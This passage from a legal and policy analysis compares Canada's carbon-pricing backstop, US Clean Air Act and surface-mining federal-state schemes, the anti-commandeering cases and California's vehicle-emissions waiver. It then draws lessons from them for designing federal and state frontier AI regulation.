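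Wagner accepted that the Act had a clear effect on the provinces, since it might override a province's preferred balance between its economy and the environment. But he considered the effect limited, because provinces could choose any pricing system that met the standard and could regulate emissions in other ways without federal supervision. He weighed this effect against irreversible harm across the country, which would fall most heavily on Indigenous peoples, the Arctic and the coasts, and concluded in paragraph 206 that the harm justified the intrusion.

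Ontario had also challenged the charges themselves. The majority held that they were valid regulatory charges, not taxes in the constitutional sense, according to a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff.

### How the backstop form helped

If Parliament had relied on the national concern doctrine to replace the provincial systems with a single national carbon tax, the law would have been much harder to defend. The federal government could not have said that it was only filling gaps, and the provinces would have lost far more power.

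The backstop helped the Act at nearly every step of the Court's analysis. It kept the Act's subject narrow and gave the federal government a role that no province could play. Because the federal charge applied only where a province had failed to act, it also addressed the problem that the inability test is meant to identify. Wagner wrote in paragraph 195 that the power would let the federal government do only "what the provinces cannot do to protect themselves from this grave harm".

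He also distinguished the Act from a scheme that provinces could choose to join. In 2011 the Court had rejected a draft federal securities law that let provinces opt in, which its drafters hoped enough would do to create a national system. The carbon-pricing Act, by contrast, held every province to its standard "at all times", the Court wrote in paragraph 81, even where the federal charge did not apply. This matters for the inability test because a government that designs a law to work without some provinces will struggle to show that one province's absence would jeopardize it.

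A federal law can also let provincial rules replace its own without relying on national concern. The Canadian Environmental Protection Act allows this when the provincial rules are equivalent, and the Court upheld that Act's controls on toxic substances in 1997 under the criminal law power. Wagner considered the equivalence provision just one feature of a broader law that banned certain kinds of pollution, whereas the backstop was the main point of the carbon-pricing Act.

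### Côté and the cabinet's discretion

Justice Suzanne Côté agreed with the majority that minimum standards for carbon prices could be a matter of national concern, but she would have found the Act unconstitutional as written because, in her view, it set no such standards. It left cabinet to decide which provinces to list, which fuels to cover and how the industrial system would work. One section let cabinet amend parts of the Act by regulation, a power lawyers call a Henry VIII clause.

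The majority replied that legislatures have long delegated broad powers. In 1883 the Privy Council allowed Ontario to hand the regulation of taverns to a board, and in 1918 the Supreme Court upheld a Henry VIII clause. Cabinet could use its powers only for the Act's purpose, and courts could review what it did. For example, Cabinet could not add a fuel that releases no greenhouse gases when burned, or extend the industrial system to anything other than an industrial facility.

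Precedent better supported the majority's side of this argument. But its examples all involve a cabinet that does too much, and judicial review is a weaker protection against one that does too little, because listing a province is discretionary. Côté's description of the Act as having no fixed minimum looks accurate after the cuts to the fuel charge and the industrial price, whether or not the lack of a minimum made the Act unconstitutional.

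### Brown and Rowe on federal supervision

Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe each wrote a full dissent and agreed with the other's. Brown described the Act's subject more broadly than Wagner had, as reducing emissions by making fuel more expensive and pricing industrial emissions. He argued that the backstop design defeats the constitutional case for the Act, because inviting provinces to price carbon presupposes that they have the power to do so. If they do, he reasoned, the subject is provincial and Parliament cannot claim it as a national concern.

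Bankes and colleagues answer that no province can regulate another's emissions. They quote British Columbia's attorney general, who argued that the provinces unable to act were the ones suffering the consequences. This is a convincing reply. Nova Scotia can price its own carbon perfectly well and still have no way to make Alberta do the same. (One of the three commentators, Martin Olszynski, had been a lawyer for a group that intervened in support of the Act.)

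Rowe saw the national concern doctrine as a last resort. He accepted that provinces affect each other all the time, and said courts should have a "strong empirical base" before deciding that such effects put a subject beyond provincial control. He thought the majority had permanently changed the bargain on which Canada was founded.

Both judges also objected to what they saw as a supervisory model of federalism, in which provinces may use their own powers only in ways that the federal cabinet approves. Some of Wagner's wording gave them grounds for this objection. He wrote in paragraph 79 that the "only thing not permitted" was for a province to have no carbon price or one that was too weak.

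Bankes and colleagues think Wagner misdescribed the Act there, because it doesn't forbid provinces from doing anything. A province with a weak carbon price keeps its law, and the federal government may add its own charge to make up the difference. They compare this to income tax, where a province can excuse a company from provincial tax but can't stop the federal government from collecting its own, and nobody says Ottawa is supervising provincial tax policy.

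That is legally correct and an important point in the Act's favour. But Brown and Rowe described a real practical effect, since a province that wanted to keep the federal system out had to satisfy federal officials that it met the benchmark. Income tax involves no such assessment. Wagner himself accepted that the Act brought some federal supervision, but thought the Act's purpose and ordinary administrative law limited that supervision.

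Bankes and colleagues also fault the dissenters for treating the federal government as the only threat to a province's autonomy, when another province's decisions can do just as much damage. Alberta and Saskatchewan keep most of the jobs and royalties from their oil and gas, while the rest of the country and the world bear much of the environmental harm. A province in that position has a strong incentive to choose a weaker rule than its neighbours would like.

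### Whether any subject could qualify

In dissent, Brown repeated Huscroft's warning about the word "national", arguing that "minimum national standards" added nothing to the Act's true subject. No province can set a standard for the whole country, so if that counts as provincial inability, Parliament could set minimum standards for schools, hospitals or anything else.

Wagner answered in paragraph 209 that the federal government must meet all the requirements together, and he put particular weight on harm to other provinces. If Parliament set a national minimum for school curricula, the law would pass the first part of the inability test, because no province could do that alone. But the law should still fail, because one province's poor curriculum would not stop schools elsewhere from teaching well, and it would be hard to call its effects on other provinces grave.

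The critics are therefore right that almost any national standard would pass one part of the test. But the whole test is harder to pass than they claim if courts take the requirement of grave harm seriously. Brown doubted that courts could, calling the requirement "almost uselessly subjective". Bankes and colleagues concede that words like "grave" leave room for judgment, but think such words at least give judges and governments something definite to argue about.

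Bankes and colleagues would have avoided the word "standards" because they thought it made the Act sound more intrusive than it was. In their view, Parliament had created a federal charge that applied under certain conditions.

### The limit set in 2023

The Supreme Court of Canada took a stricter view of federal environmental power in *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023). The Act let the federal government assess large projects, such as mines and dams, and block those it considered contrary to the public interest. Wagner again wrote for the majority, which held that the main part of the law was unconstitutional. Côté and Rowe, who had dissented in 2021, joined him. Justices Andromache Karakatsanis and Mahmud Jamal dissented in part.

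The majority found two main faults in the Act. It let federal decision-makers block a project for reasons that had little to do with federal powers, and it defined "effects within federal jurisdiction" too broadly. The definition covered environmental changes in other provinces, which could include the effects of greenhouse gases. The 2021 ruling did not justify this breadth, because the Court had recognized a federal power to set minimum carbon prices, not to regulate emissions in general.

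The Impact Assessment Act also gave the provinces less discretion than the carbon-pricing backstop did. The federal government could keep the final decision on a mine even if the province had assessed the project itself. Parliament narrowed the law in 2024.

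## State-run programs under US clean air and surface mining law

Justices Brown and Rowe objected to Canada's backstop because it put provincial laws under federal supervision. American states have been under similar supervision since the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. Under both acts, states run approved programs, and a federal agency can step in where a state's rules fall short. The US Supreme Court has accepted this arrangement because a state can refuse to take part. But when states have refused, the federal agency has sometimes taken over years late.

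### The Clean Air Act sequence

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards that limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air, and each state plans how to meet them. Title 42 of the U.S. Code gives a state three years after the EPA sets a new standard to submit its plan. The plan must contain enforceable limits on emissions, a way to monitor the air, and assurances that the state has the staff, money and legal authority to carry it out. Under the "good neighbor" provision, the plan must also stop the state's polluters from contributing significantly to unhealthy air in other states.

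EPA then has up to 18 months to review the plan, and it must approve any plan that meets the Act's requirements. The Supreme Court repeated in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) that the agency has "no authority to question the wisdom" of a state's choice of limits. One state can therefore focus on power stations and another on factories. Once EPA approves a plan, its limits are enforceable as federal law, so EPA can take polluters to court itself if the state stops enforcing them.

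If a state submits no plan, or EPA rejects the one it submits, EPA must issue a federal plan within two years unless the state fixes the problem and gets approval first. Unlike Canada's cabinet, EPA cannot choose to do nothing. The federal plan need only cover the inadequate part of the state's plan.

A state also faces sanctions if it does not submit an acceptable plan for an area that already breaches a standard, or does not obey an EPA order to correct an old plan. Normally, after 18 months, a company that wants to build a major new source of pollution in the area must secure cuts of two tons elsewhere for every ton it adds. Six months later, the area loses most of its federal highway money. A state that fails only the good neighbor requirement does not automatically face either sanction.

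Section 116 of the Clean Air Act preserves states' power to set stricter limits than the federal ones. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that EPA can't reject a state's plan for being stricter than the national standard requires. The main exception is new vehicles, where only California can seek a waiver to set its own emission standards.

If the state and EPA each use all the time the Act allows, six and a half years can pass between a new air standard and a federal plan for a state that never wrote an acceptable plan of its own.

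### The choice in the surface mining law

Congress passed the surface mining law partly because coal states competed with one another. A state that made companies restore the land after strip mining raised the price of its coal, and buyers could buy from a neighboring state instead. National minimum standards reduced this competitive pressure.

A state that wants to regulate its own mines submits a program to the Interior Department. If the program meets the minimum standards, the state issues permits and inspects the mines, and the federal government pays up to half the cost. State rules may be stricter than federal ones. If a state submits no program, or runs its program badly, the department's Office of Surface Mining regulates the state's mines directly.

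The federal government stays involved after it approves a state program. The Environmental Law Reporter's 1981 article *High Court Pens Sweeping Endorsement of Surface Mining Law* explains that federal inspectors may still enter any mine and can order it to stop work in an emergency. The Act also sets the frequency of inspections, so a state can't keep its program without inspecting mines.

### The anti-commandeering cases

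Coal companies and the state of Virginia challenged the mining law soon after Congress passed it. They argued that it invaded powers over land use that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, trial judges in Tennessee and Iowa rejected such challenges, while those in Virginia and Indiana blocked parts of the Act.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the surface mining law in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that the law regulated coal companies, which Congress may do under its power over interstate commerce. The law did not make Virginia spend money or enforce anything, because the federal government would bear the full regulatory burden if the state declined to run a program. Since Congress could have displaced state mining rules altogether, it could also let states keep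 regulating on federal terms.

Congress went further in a 1985 law on low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing from hospitals and power stations. It wanted each state to arrange for the disposal of its own waste, alone or with its neighbors. States that met the law's deadlines would receive money, and those that missed them could lose access to disposal sites in other states. A state that still had no arrangement by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste or compensate the companies that produced it.

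In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the first two incentives and struck down the third by 6 to 3. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the third gave New York no real choice, because Congress could not lawfully order the state either to take the waste or to regulate it. She was also concerned that if Congress made a state pass an unpopular rule, voters would blame state politicians who had no say in it rather than members of Congress.

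O'Connor confirmed that Congress may lawfully encourage states to cooperate. It may attach conditions to federal money and, where it has power to regulate a private activity, let states choose between regulating that activity to federal standards and having federal regulation displace their law.

Justice Byron White pointed out in his dissent that the states had negotiated the waste scheme themselves and asked Congress to enact it. He thought the ruling would give Congress less reason to defer to states, since displacing their laws would now be legally safer than enlisting their help. His concern was reasonable, but O'Connor's rule does at least force Congress to bear the financial or electoral burden of a federal program if it wants one everywhere.

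*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to officials. Congress had required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, challenged the requirement, and the Court sided with them 5 to 4. Justice Stephen Breyer noted in dissent that in Germany, Switzerland and the European Union, member states carry out many of the central government's laws, which some people there see as protecting local power. The majority did not think foreign practice helped in interpreting the American Constitution. It left open whether Congress may require states merely to hand over information.

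Caminker, in an encyclopedia entry on *New York v. United States*, writes that the two cases leave Congress "ample authority to encourage" states but little authority to coerce them. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found that a condition on federal funding was coercive. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, which states run with federal money. A state that refused the expansion risked losing all its Medicaid funding, including the money for people already covered.

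That money made up more than 10% of an average state's budget. Seven of the nine justices found the threat unconstitutional, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". In 1987, the Court had let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, which put less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget at risk. The Court has never said where between those two budget shares pressure becomes coercion. In 2015, a federal appeals court rejected Texas's argument that the Clean Air Act's highway sanction was coercive, partly because much less money was at stake for the state than in the Medicaid case.

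After the ruling, states could refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds. Ten still hadn't joined by 2025, although the federal government pays 90% of the cost. Money alone is therefore unlikely to bring every state into a national AI scheme, particularly states whose leaders object to the policy.

The last case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), concerned a federal law that barred most states from authorizing betting on sports. New Jersey wanted to allow it, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban. Justice Samuel Alito saw no real difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. He wrote that to displace state law, Congress must regulate private actors, either by restricting what they do or by giving them rights.

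This holding casts doubt on the AI moratorium. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, adds that the ten-year version strained the limits of preemption because it did not depend on any conflict with federal law. Supporters of a moratorium could point to the 1978 law that bars states from regulating airline fares. That law is also worded as an order to states, but Alito accepted it because in substance it gives airlines a right to set their own prices. A moratorium might survive if a court read it as giving AI companies a similar right.

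Applied to a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI accidents, the cases give fairly clear answers.

| What Congress might do | Lawful? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to report to a federal agency within 72 hours | Yes | *Hodel* |
| Let states with good enough rules run the scheme, and have the agency run it elsewhere | Yes | *Hodel*, *New York* |
| Pay states to help, on clear terms related to the purpose of the money | Yes | *New York* |
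| Cut off all of a state's Medicaid money if it refuses | No | *NFIB* |
| Order state legislatures to pass a 72-hour law | No | *New York* |
| Order state police to collect and investigate the reports | No | *Printz* |
| Forbid states to pass reporting laws, without regulating developers or giving them any rights | No | *Murphy* |

A true backstop fits comfortably within these limits, because Congress would regulate developers directly and no state would have to do anything.

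### What happened when Tennessee and Texas refused

Tennessee won approval for its mining program in 1982. Federal officials soon concluded that the state was enforcing it poorly, and in the spring of 1984 they began taking over parts of it. The legislature responded by repealing the state's surface mining law. The Interior Department became the regulator of Tennessee's coal mines that October.

Coal companies there still needed permits and had to meet the national standards. The state no longer had to pay its share of the cost, but it gave up its say over permits. Marshall had described the choice in roughly these terms in *Hodel*. In 2018 the legislature passed a law to seek the program back.

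Texas refused the much smaller task of adding greenhouse gases to its air permit rules. Companies need a permit under the Clean Air Act to build a large new plant, and most states issue these permits themselves. EPA required the permits to cover greenhouse gases from January 2011, and it told 13 states to update their plans because their permit rules did not include those gases. In August 2010, Texas's attorney general, Greg Abbott, and the head of its environmental agency replied that the state had "neither the authority nor the intention" to do so.

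The refusal meant that federal law would soon require companies in Texas to get permits that nobody in the state could issue, so construction of large plants would have had to stop. EPA took over greenhouse gas permits there in the last days of December 2010. The usual procedure would have taken months longer, so the agency declared that it had erred in approving Texas's plan in 1992 and corrected the error by substituting its own rules.

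Texas and several industry groups sued. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case, ruling that the takeover had not harmed them because companies could not have obtained valid permits without it. But companies had to apply to the state for a permit covering other pollutants and to EPA for one covering greenhouse gases, and they complained of delays. Also in 2013, the Texas legislature told the state agency to start issuing greenhouse gas permits, and EPA handed the work over in 2014.

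EPA could act within months in Texas because it already had a complete set of federal permit rules and needed only to apply them to one more state. Texas companies disliked dealing with two regulators, which gave the state a reason to rejoin. A state that hosts a frontier developer might face the same pressure, but most states have no frontier developers and would lose nothing by staying out.

Designers of a federal backstop have to assume that many states will decline to run their own programs at the same time, and give the federal agency enough staff to cover them all. Coal mines require inspectors in the field. Frontier AI is easier to staff, because a single office could oversee the few companies that train the largest models.

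### Late plans and late federal action

The Clean Air Act's timetable can slip badly, as it did in EPA's handling of the 2015 ozone standard. Ground-level ozone forms from other pollutants, including nitrogen oxides from power stations and factories, and wind carries it across state lines. EPA tightened the standard from 75 to 70 parts per billion in October 2015, so state plans were due in October 2018.

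In December 2019 EPA found that seven states had submitted no plan to control pollution blowing into other states. The finding gave EPA two years to issue a federal plan, and that deadline passed in January 2022. Environmental groups sued over four of those states that March, as Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program recounts in *Air Transport Rules* (2026). A settlement gave EPA until March 15, 2023 to issue plans for Pennsylvania, Utah and Virginia, and until June 2024 for New Mexico. EPA released its plan for the first three states on the day of the settlement deadline, about 14 months after the deadline set by the Act.

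Most states had submitted plans, but EPA did not act on them for over two years, then rejected 21 of them in February 2023. The states were also partly to blame. According to the dissenting opinion in *Ohio*, 21 of the 23 states that EPA wanted to put under a federal plan had proposed no new cuts in nitrogen oxides, and the other two had submitted nothing. Many of the 21 said their pollution did not affect other states' compliance, or that they had no cheap way to reduce it further.

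EPA published the federal plan in June 2023, more than seven and a half years after it set the standard. That was over a year longer than the deadlines allowed in total, and outside groups had to sue to get the plan issued. EPA's duty to act is mandatory, but a court can enforce it only after the agency has missed the deadline, and the usual remedy is a new deadline.

Other plans are even more overdue. In 2015 EPA told 36 states to submit corrected plans by November 2016, removing exemptions that let plants pollute more during startup, shutdown or malfunction. The D.C. Circuit struck down part of that order in 2024. In June 2026 EPA (2026) withdrew its findings against six state and local agencies, which ended the deadlines for sanctions and federal plans that those findings had triggered. Four state agencies still owed corrections that month, according to *Power Plant Startup, Shutdown,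 and Malfunction Rule* (2026) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

### Ohio v. EPA

The federal ozone plan, called the Good Neighbor Plan, covered power stations and several other industries in 23 states. To decide how much each state had to cut, EPA listed the available pollution controls and calculated what each typically costs per ton of nitrogen oxides removed. It then looked for the point beyond which extra spending would achieve little more, which it called the "knee in the curve". Every state had to reduce its emissions by the amount that controls up to that point would achieve.

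EPA could apply this plan only to states whose own plans it had rejected or never received. Opponents therefore challenged the rejections state by state in regional appeals courts instead of bringing one case in Washington, and judges temporarily suspended the rejections for 12 states. EPA had to temporarily drop those states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions it had meant to address, from the federal plan.

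Ohio, Indiana and West Virginia, along with industry groups, then asked the Supreme Court to suspend the plan for those still under it. On June 27, 2024, the Court agreed by 5 to 4. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned explanation for the plan, as the law requires. He reasoned that the most cost-effective controls might change if a different mix of states and industries remained. In his reading, people had raised this problem while EPA was drafting the plan. EPA had responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force in the remaining states, but had not explained why it would still make sense there.

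Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by the Court's three liberal justices, thought the problem probably did not exist. EPA had calculated the limits from nationwide data on each industry, so a factory in Ohio would face the same limit whether the plan covered 23 states or 11. The agency had explained this in April 2024, when it turned down requests to reconsider the plan. Barrett also doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough during the drafting for EPA to answer it.

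The Federalist Society's *Ohio v. EPA*, a commentary sympathetic to the ruling, describes the early warnings as "prophetic". *Every Court Everywhere All at Once* (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, agrees with Barrett about the record. Barrett's argument is stronger. Some commenters rightly warned that courts might overturn the rejections, but the closest comment Gorsuch found was one sentence about the need for new modelling, in a complaint that EPA had proposed the federal plan too early. The majority found only that EPA had not explained why the plan would work with 11 states, not that it would fail.

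The ruling creates a problem for any agency-written backstop, because the number of states under a backstop is meant to change. The Yale essay suggests four ways for an agency to protect such a rule. The agency can explain why the rule works for any group of states, or concede that it does not. It can include a formula that adjusts the requirements when states drop out, or give reasons for leaving the question until a court has removed a state.

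The first option would be easy for many AI rules. A 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents makes equal sense whether it covers developers in one state or in fifty. A rule that divided a shared burden among states, as the ozone plan did, would need more care. Congress could also write the main requirements into the statute, because courts require agencies, but not legislators, to give reasoned explanations.

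### The plan since 2024

EPA suspended the Good Neighbor Plan nationwide in November 2024. In December it published the explanation that the Supreme Court had found missing, arguing that the plan worked however many states it covered. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, EPA announced that it would reconsider the plan and work with states whose own plans it had rejected. The D.C. Circuit put the main lawsuit on hold in April, before EPA could defend its explanation in court.

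In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Oklahoma v. EPA* that challenges to the rejection of Oklahoma's and Utah's plans belonged in a regional appeals court, not the D.C. Circuit. The ruling makes a repeat of the state-by-state litigation more likely. An agency that rejects twenty state plans for the same reason may have to defend that reason in several courts, and it can win in some and lose in others.

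In its *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* (2026), EPA proposed in January 2026 to approve the interstate ozone plans of Alabama, Arizona, Kentucky, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nevada, New Mexico and Tennessee. The agency had rejected five in 2023 and proposed to reject the other three. It now concluded that the eight states did not contribute significantly to ozone problems elsewhere. Several states and industry groups praised the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Applaud EPA's Move to Approve Ozone Pollution Plans* (2026). EPA said it would deal with the remaining states in a separate action.

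EPA reached opposite conclusions about the same state plans in 2023 and 2026, although neither the Act nor the ozone standard had changed. Some of the difference may reflect honest disagreement about what counts as a "significant" contribution, which the Act does not define. But a state can fail an equivalence test under one president and pass it under the next without changing its rules. EPA could change how it applied the test and reach a result similar to the one Canada's government reached by rewriting its benchmark.

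EPA's change of approach also undid an earlier court victory. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had upheld the agency's rejection of Texas's plan in March 2025. A year later, the court withdrew that opinion and overturned the rejection because EPA had not settled how it would now judge such plans. Louisiana asked the court to do the same for its plan and lost in July 2026, because the court had upheld that rejection on procedural grounds, which EPA's new approach did not affect.

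As of that month, EPA had not enforced the Good Neighbor Plan since suspending it and had not formally repealed it. Some of the downwind states the plan was meant to help had an August 2024 deadline for meeting the 2015 ozone standard.

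## California's vehicle-emissions waiver

The Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones, with new cars and trucks as the main exception. Section 209 bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, and lets only California ask EPA to waive the ban. Section 177 lets other states adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of standards, however many states want stricter ones than the federal government's.

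### How California got its exception

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits at first, then argued that California was a special case and nobody else needed to follow it. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, the companies asked for national standards instead. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry had learned it could tolerate two standards, but not more.

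The clause that creates the waiver for new vehicles covers any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had, though the clause doesn't name it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), Congress thought California's air was bad enough to justify tougher rules, and some members also saw the state as "a unique laboratory" for pollution controls. Senator George Murphy of California told Congress in 1967 that his state would act as a "testing agent" for the country.

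The federal government drew its first emission standards largely from California's, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). In 1988 California began requiring new cars to carry diagnostic systems that monitor their emissions, and two years later Congress followed California by requiring them nationwide.

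Congress added the opt-in for other states in 1977. They need no waiver of their own but must give manufacturers two years' notice. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California estimates that it and these states account for about 40% of new cars and light trucks registered in the United States, and about a quarter of new heavy vehicles.

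A state that opts into California's standards cannot change them. New York, for example, cannot adopt rules halfway between the federal and California standards.

### The test for a waiver

California must first determine that its standards are "in the aggregate, at least as protective of public health and welfare" as the federal ones. This equivalence test applies to the standards as a whole, so California can be laxer on one pollutant if its standards are at least equally protective overall.

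EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination is arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the part of the Act that requires regulators to consider cost, available technology and the time manufacturers need to prepare.

The test strongly favors California. EPA has granted the state more than 100 waivers and refused only one outright. But approval can be slow. EPA opened California's request on small engines, such as those in lawn mowers and leaf blowers, for public comment in May 2023 and approved it about 19 months later.

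### The dispute over greenhouse gases

In 2002 California became the first state to pass a law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars. The law made the second condition much harder to apply. Smog builds up in California because of the state's geography, weather and many cars, but carbon dioxide from a car in Los Angeles has the same effect on the climate as the same amount from a car in Ohio.

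The federal government has changed its position each time the presidency has changed parties.

| Year | President | Federal decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Bush | EPA refuses a waiver for California's first greenhouse gas standards |
| 2009 | Obama | EPA grants it |
| 2013 | Obama | EPA grants a waiver for a combined smog and climate program, Advanced Clean Cars |
| 2019 | Trump | EPA withdraws the program's greenhouse gas and electric-car parts |
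| 2022 | Biden | EPA restores them |
| 2025 | Trump | Congress cancels three newer waivers |
| 2026 | Trump | EPA sends six more waivers to Congress for possible repeal |

Critics say California is using a power that Congress meant for smog. The Heritage Foundation's *Biden's California Waiver* argues that the state's electric-car rules serve global climate goals and have little to do with conditions particular to California. EPA had answered similar criticism when it granted the 2009 waiver, saying that climate change worsens California's smog and threatens its water supply, coasts and forests. In 2013 EPA also pointed to the state's long-standing need for its own vehicle program, which is much easier to show than a need for each new standard.

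Both readings fit the words of the Act. If every standard must address a local problem, the critics have the better argument, because climate change harms other places as badly as California and the state's own cars cause very little of it. But California's argument is stronger if the condition applies to its program as a whole, since its smog is still among the worst in the country.

The 2019 withdrawal also raised the question of whether EPA can take back a waiver. The Act has no express provision for doing so, according to Mondaq's *Up in the Air*. California sued, but Joe Biden took office before the courts reached a final decision, and EPA then restored the waiver. Meanwhile, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing emissions. They had already invested in cleaner cars, and demand for electric cars was growing.

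### The challenges to the restored waiver

Ohio and other states challenged the 2022 restoration, as did companies that make and sell fuel. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a different case from the Supreme Court's ruling of the same name on the Good Neighbor Plan.

The states argued that Congress cannot give one state a power it denies to the rest, because the Constitution requires it to treat all states as equals. The court held that Congress may treat states differently when it regulates commerce. The holding matters for any AI law that favors one state, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on this question for waivers.

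The fuel companies argued that EPA had exceeded its powers under the Act. The D.C. Circuit did not decide that question because it found that the companies had no standing to sue. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, and the judges saw no evidence that they would build more gasoline cars in the years at issue if the waiver disappeared. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed the ruling on standing, reasoning that striking down California's rules would probably restore at least some of the companies' lost sales.

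The case then went back to the D.C. Circuit, which has repeatedly put it on hold. EPA told the court in March 2026 that it might take action that would make a ruling unnecessary. The litigation has therefore not settled whether the Act allows waivers for greenhouse gases.

### How Congress cancelled three waivers

In February 2025 the Trump administration tried a faster method, the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress repeal new agency rules by a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Once Congress repeals a rule, the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

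EPA sent Congress three waivers granted under Biden. The first covered Advanced Clean Cars II, which would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars in California by 2035. The second covered a rule requiring manufacturers to sell more zero-emission trucks, and the third covered limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles.

EPA had always said that waivers were not rules. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the 1996 Act covers, agreed, explaining that a rule applies general principles to future conduct, while a waiver decides one state's request on its particular facts. The Senate parliamentarian also agreed. Some Republican senators did not want to overrule the parliamentarian, so their leaders had the Senate adopt a procedural ruling to avoid doing so. Congress passed all three repeals, and President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

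California and ten other states sued the same day in federal court in Northern California. They argue that the repeals violated the separation of powers and the constitutional position of the states, and that EPA had no authority to relabel the waivers as rules. The government replied, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025).

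### Where matters stand in late 2026

EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, including the one from 2009, and another two in July. Guillén (2026) reported in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* that carmakers would face no federal or state greenhouse gas limits if Congress repealed the June group.

EPA now said that waivers were rules because they had "prospective, national effects", since other states could adopt California's standards. In 2009 it had considered and rejected the same point, saying that a waiver directly decides only California's rights and that any effect in other states comes from section 177. EPA was thus using other states' ability to opt in to California's standards as a reason to let Congress repeal them.

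This time California asked for an injunction before Congress voted. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington ordered EPA to restore the four waivers to their previous status. EPA had argued both that it had determined that the waivers were rules and that it had merely sent Congress a report, which Howell called "Orwellian doublethink". EPA also relied on a clause in the 1996 Act that bars courts from reviewing decisions made under it. Howell answered that, under that reading, an agency could escape review by calling anything a rule.

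The administration appealed on September 15. California had already asked Howell for a similar order on the two July waivers, which cover ships in port and harbor craft. On November 4, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republicans urged the appeals court to overturn the injunction, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). By then, the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the June group under its fast-track rules.

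The older waivers therefore survive for now, while the three that Congress cancelled in 2025 remain cancelled. California's suit over those three was still pending in November. Ann Carlson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, thinks Howell's reasoning could help California in that suit, but points out in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* that judges may hesitate to undo an act of Congress. Howell stopped an agency from relabelling its own decisions. A ruling for California in the pending suit would go further, because it would set aside laws that both chambers passed and the president signed.

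### A state's power by permission

The waiver let California test stricter standards without making manufacturers meet fifty different sets of rules, and other states could easily adopt California's standards if they liked the results. This arrangement worked with little conflict for four decades.

California's power depends on federal permission. Under an ordinary floor with a savings clause, a state keeps its stricter law even if the federal government objects. Section 209 bans state standards by default, so if California loses its waiver, it can no longer enforce its standard. Neither can the states that copied it, although they had no part in the dispute.

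The reversals are also hard on carmakers. They accepted the waiver because it limited the number of standards, but they spend years developing a new model and can't know which standards will apply when it goes on sale.

### Proposals for an AI waiver

The Center for American Progress presents the Clean Air Act as a model for AI law because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. The Act does this for power stations and factories, but for new vehicles it forbids stronger state protections, with an exception for California.

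Hung proposes waivers for AI, but models them on Medicaid, where states can apply for waivers to try something different. Under Hung's plan, a federal body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set technical standards, and states could get temporary waivers to test safeguards against harms such as discrimination in hiring or bias in predictive policing. Hung argues that these harms often unfold locally, so it makes sense for Boston and Phoenix to try different rules. The argument is weaker for frontier AI, because an accident could hurt people in every state.

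If Congress modeled a frontier AI waiver more closely on section 209, it would have to specify which state qualifies. It could again use a cut-off date. California passed its frontier AI law first, so an early date would admit it alone, while a later one would also admit New York and Illinois and could leave developers with four sets of rules. Congress could instead choose a state for its ability to regulate developers. California would be a good candidate on that basis too, since several of the leading developers are there and its officials can reach them easily. However, it also has the most jobs and tax revenue to lose by being strict.

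The first part of the section 209 test would carry over to AI fairly well. A state would have to show that its safety rules, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The requirement of "compelling and extraordinary conditions" would not carry over, because Californians are in no more danger from an escaped model than anyone else. If Congress copied that requirement, it would invite the same kind of dispute that arose over greenhouse gases. Congress would do better to ask whether the state has the staff to enforce its rules and whether other governments could learn something useful from them.

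An AI waiver would also need shorter timelines. A state that adopts California's vehicle standards must give carmakers two years' notice, and in that time an AI developer may replace its leading model several times. Congress could require the federal agency to decide on a waiver within, say, 90 days, and treat a missed deadline as approval.

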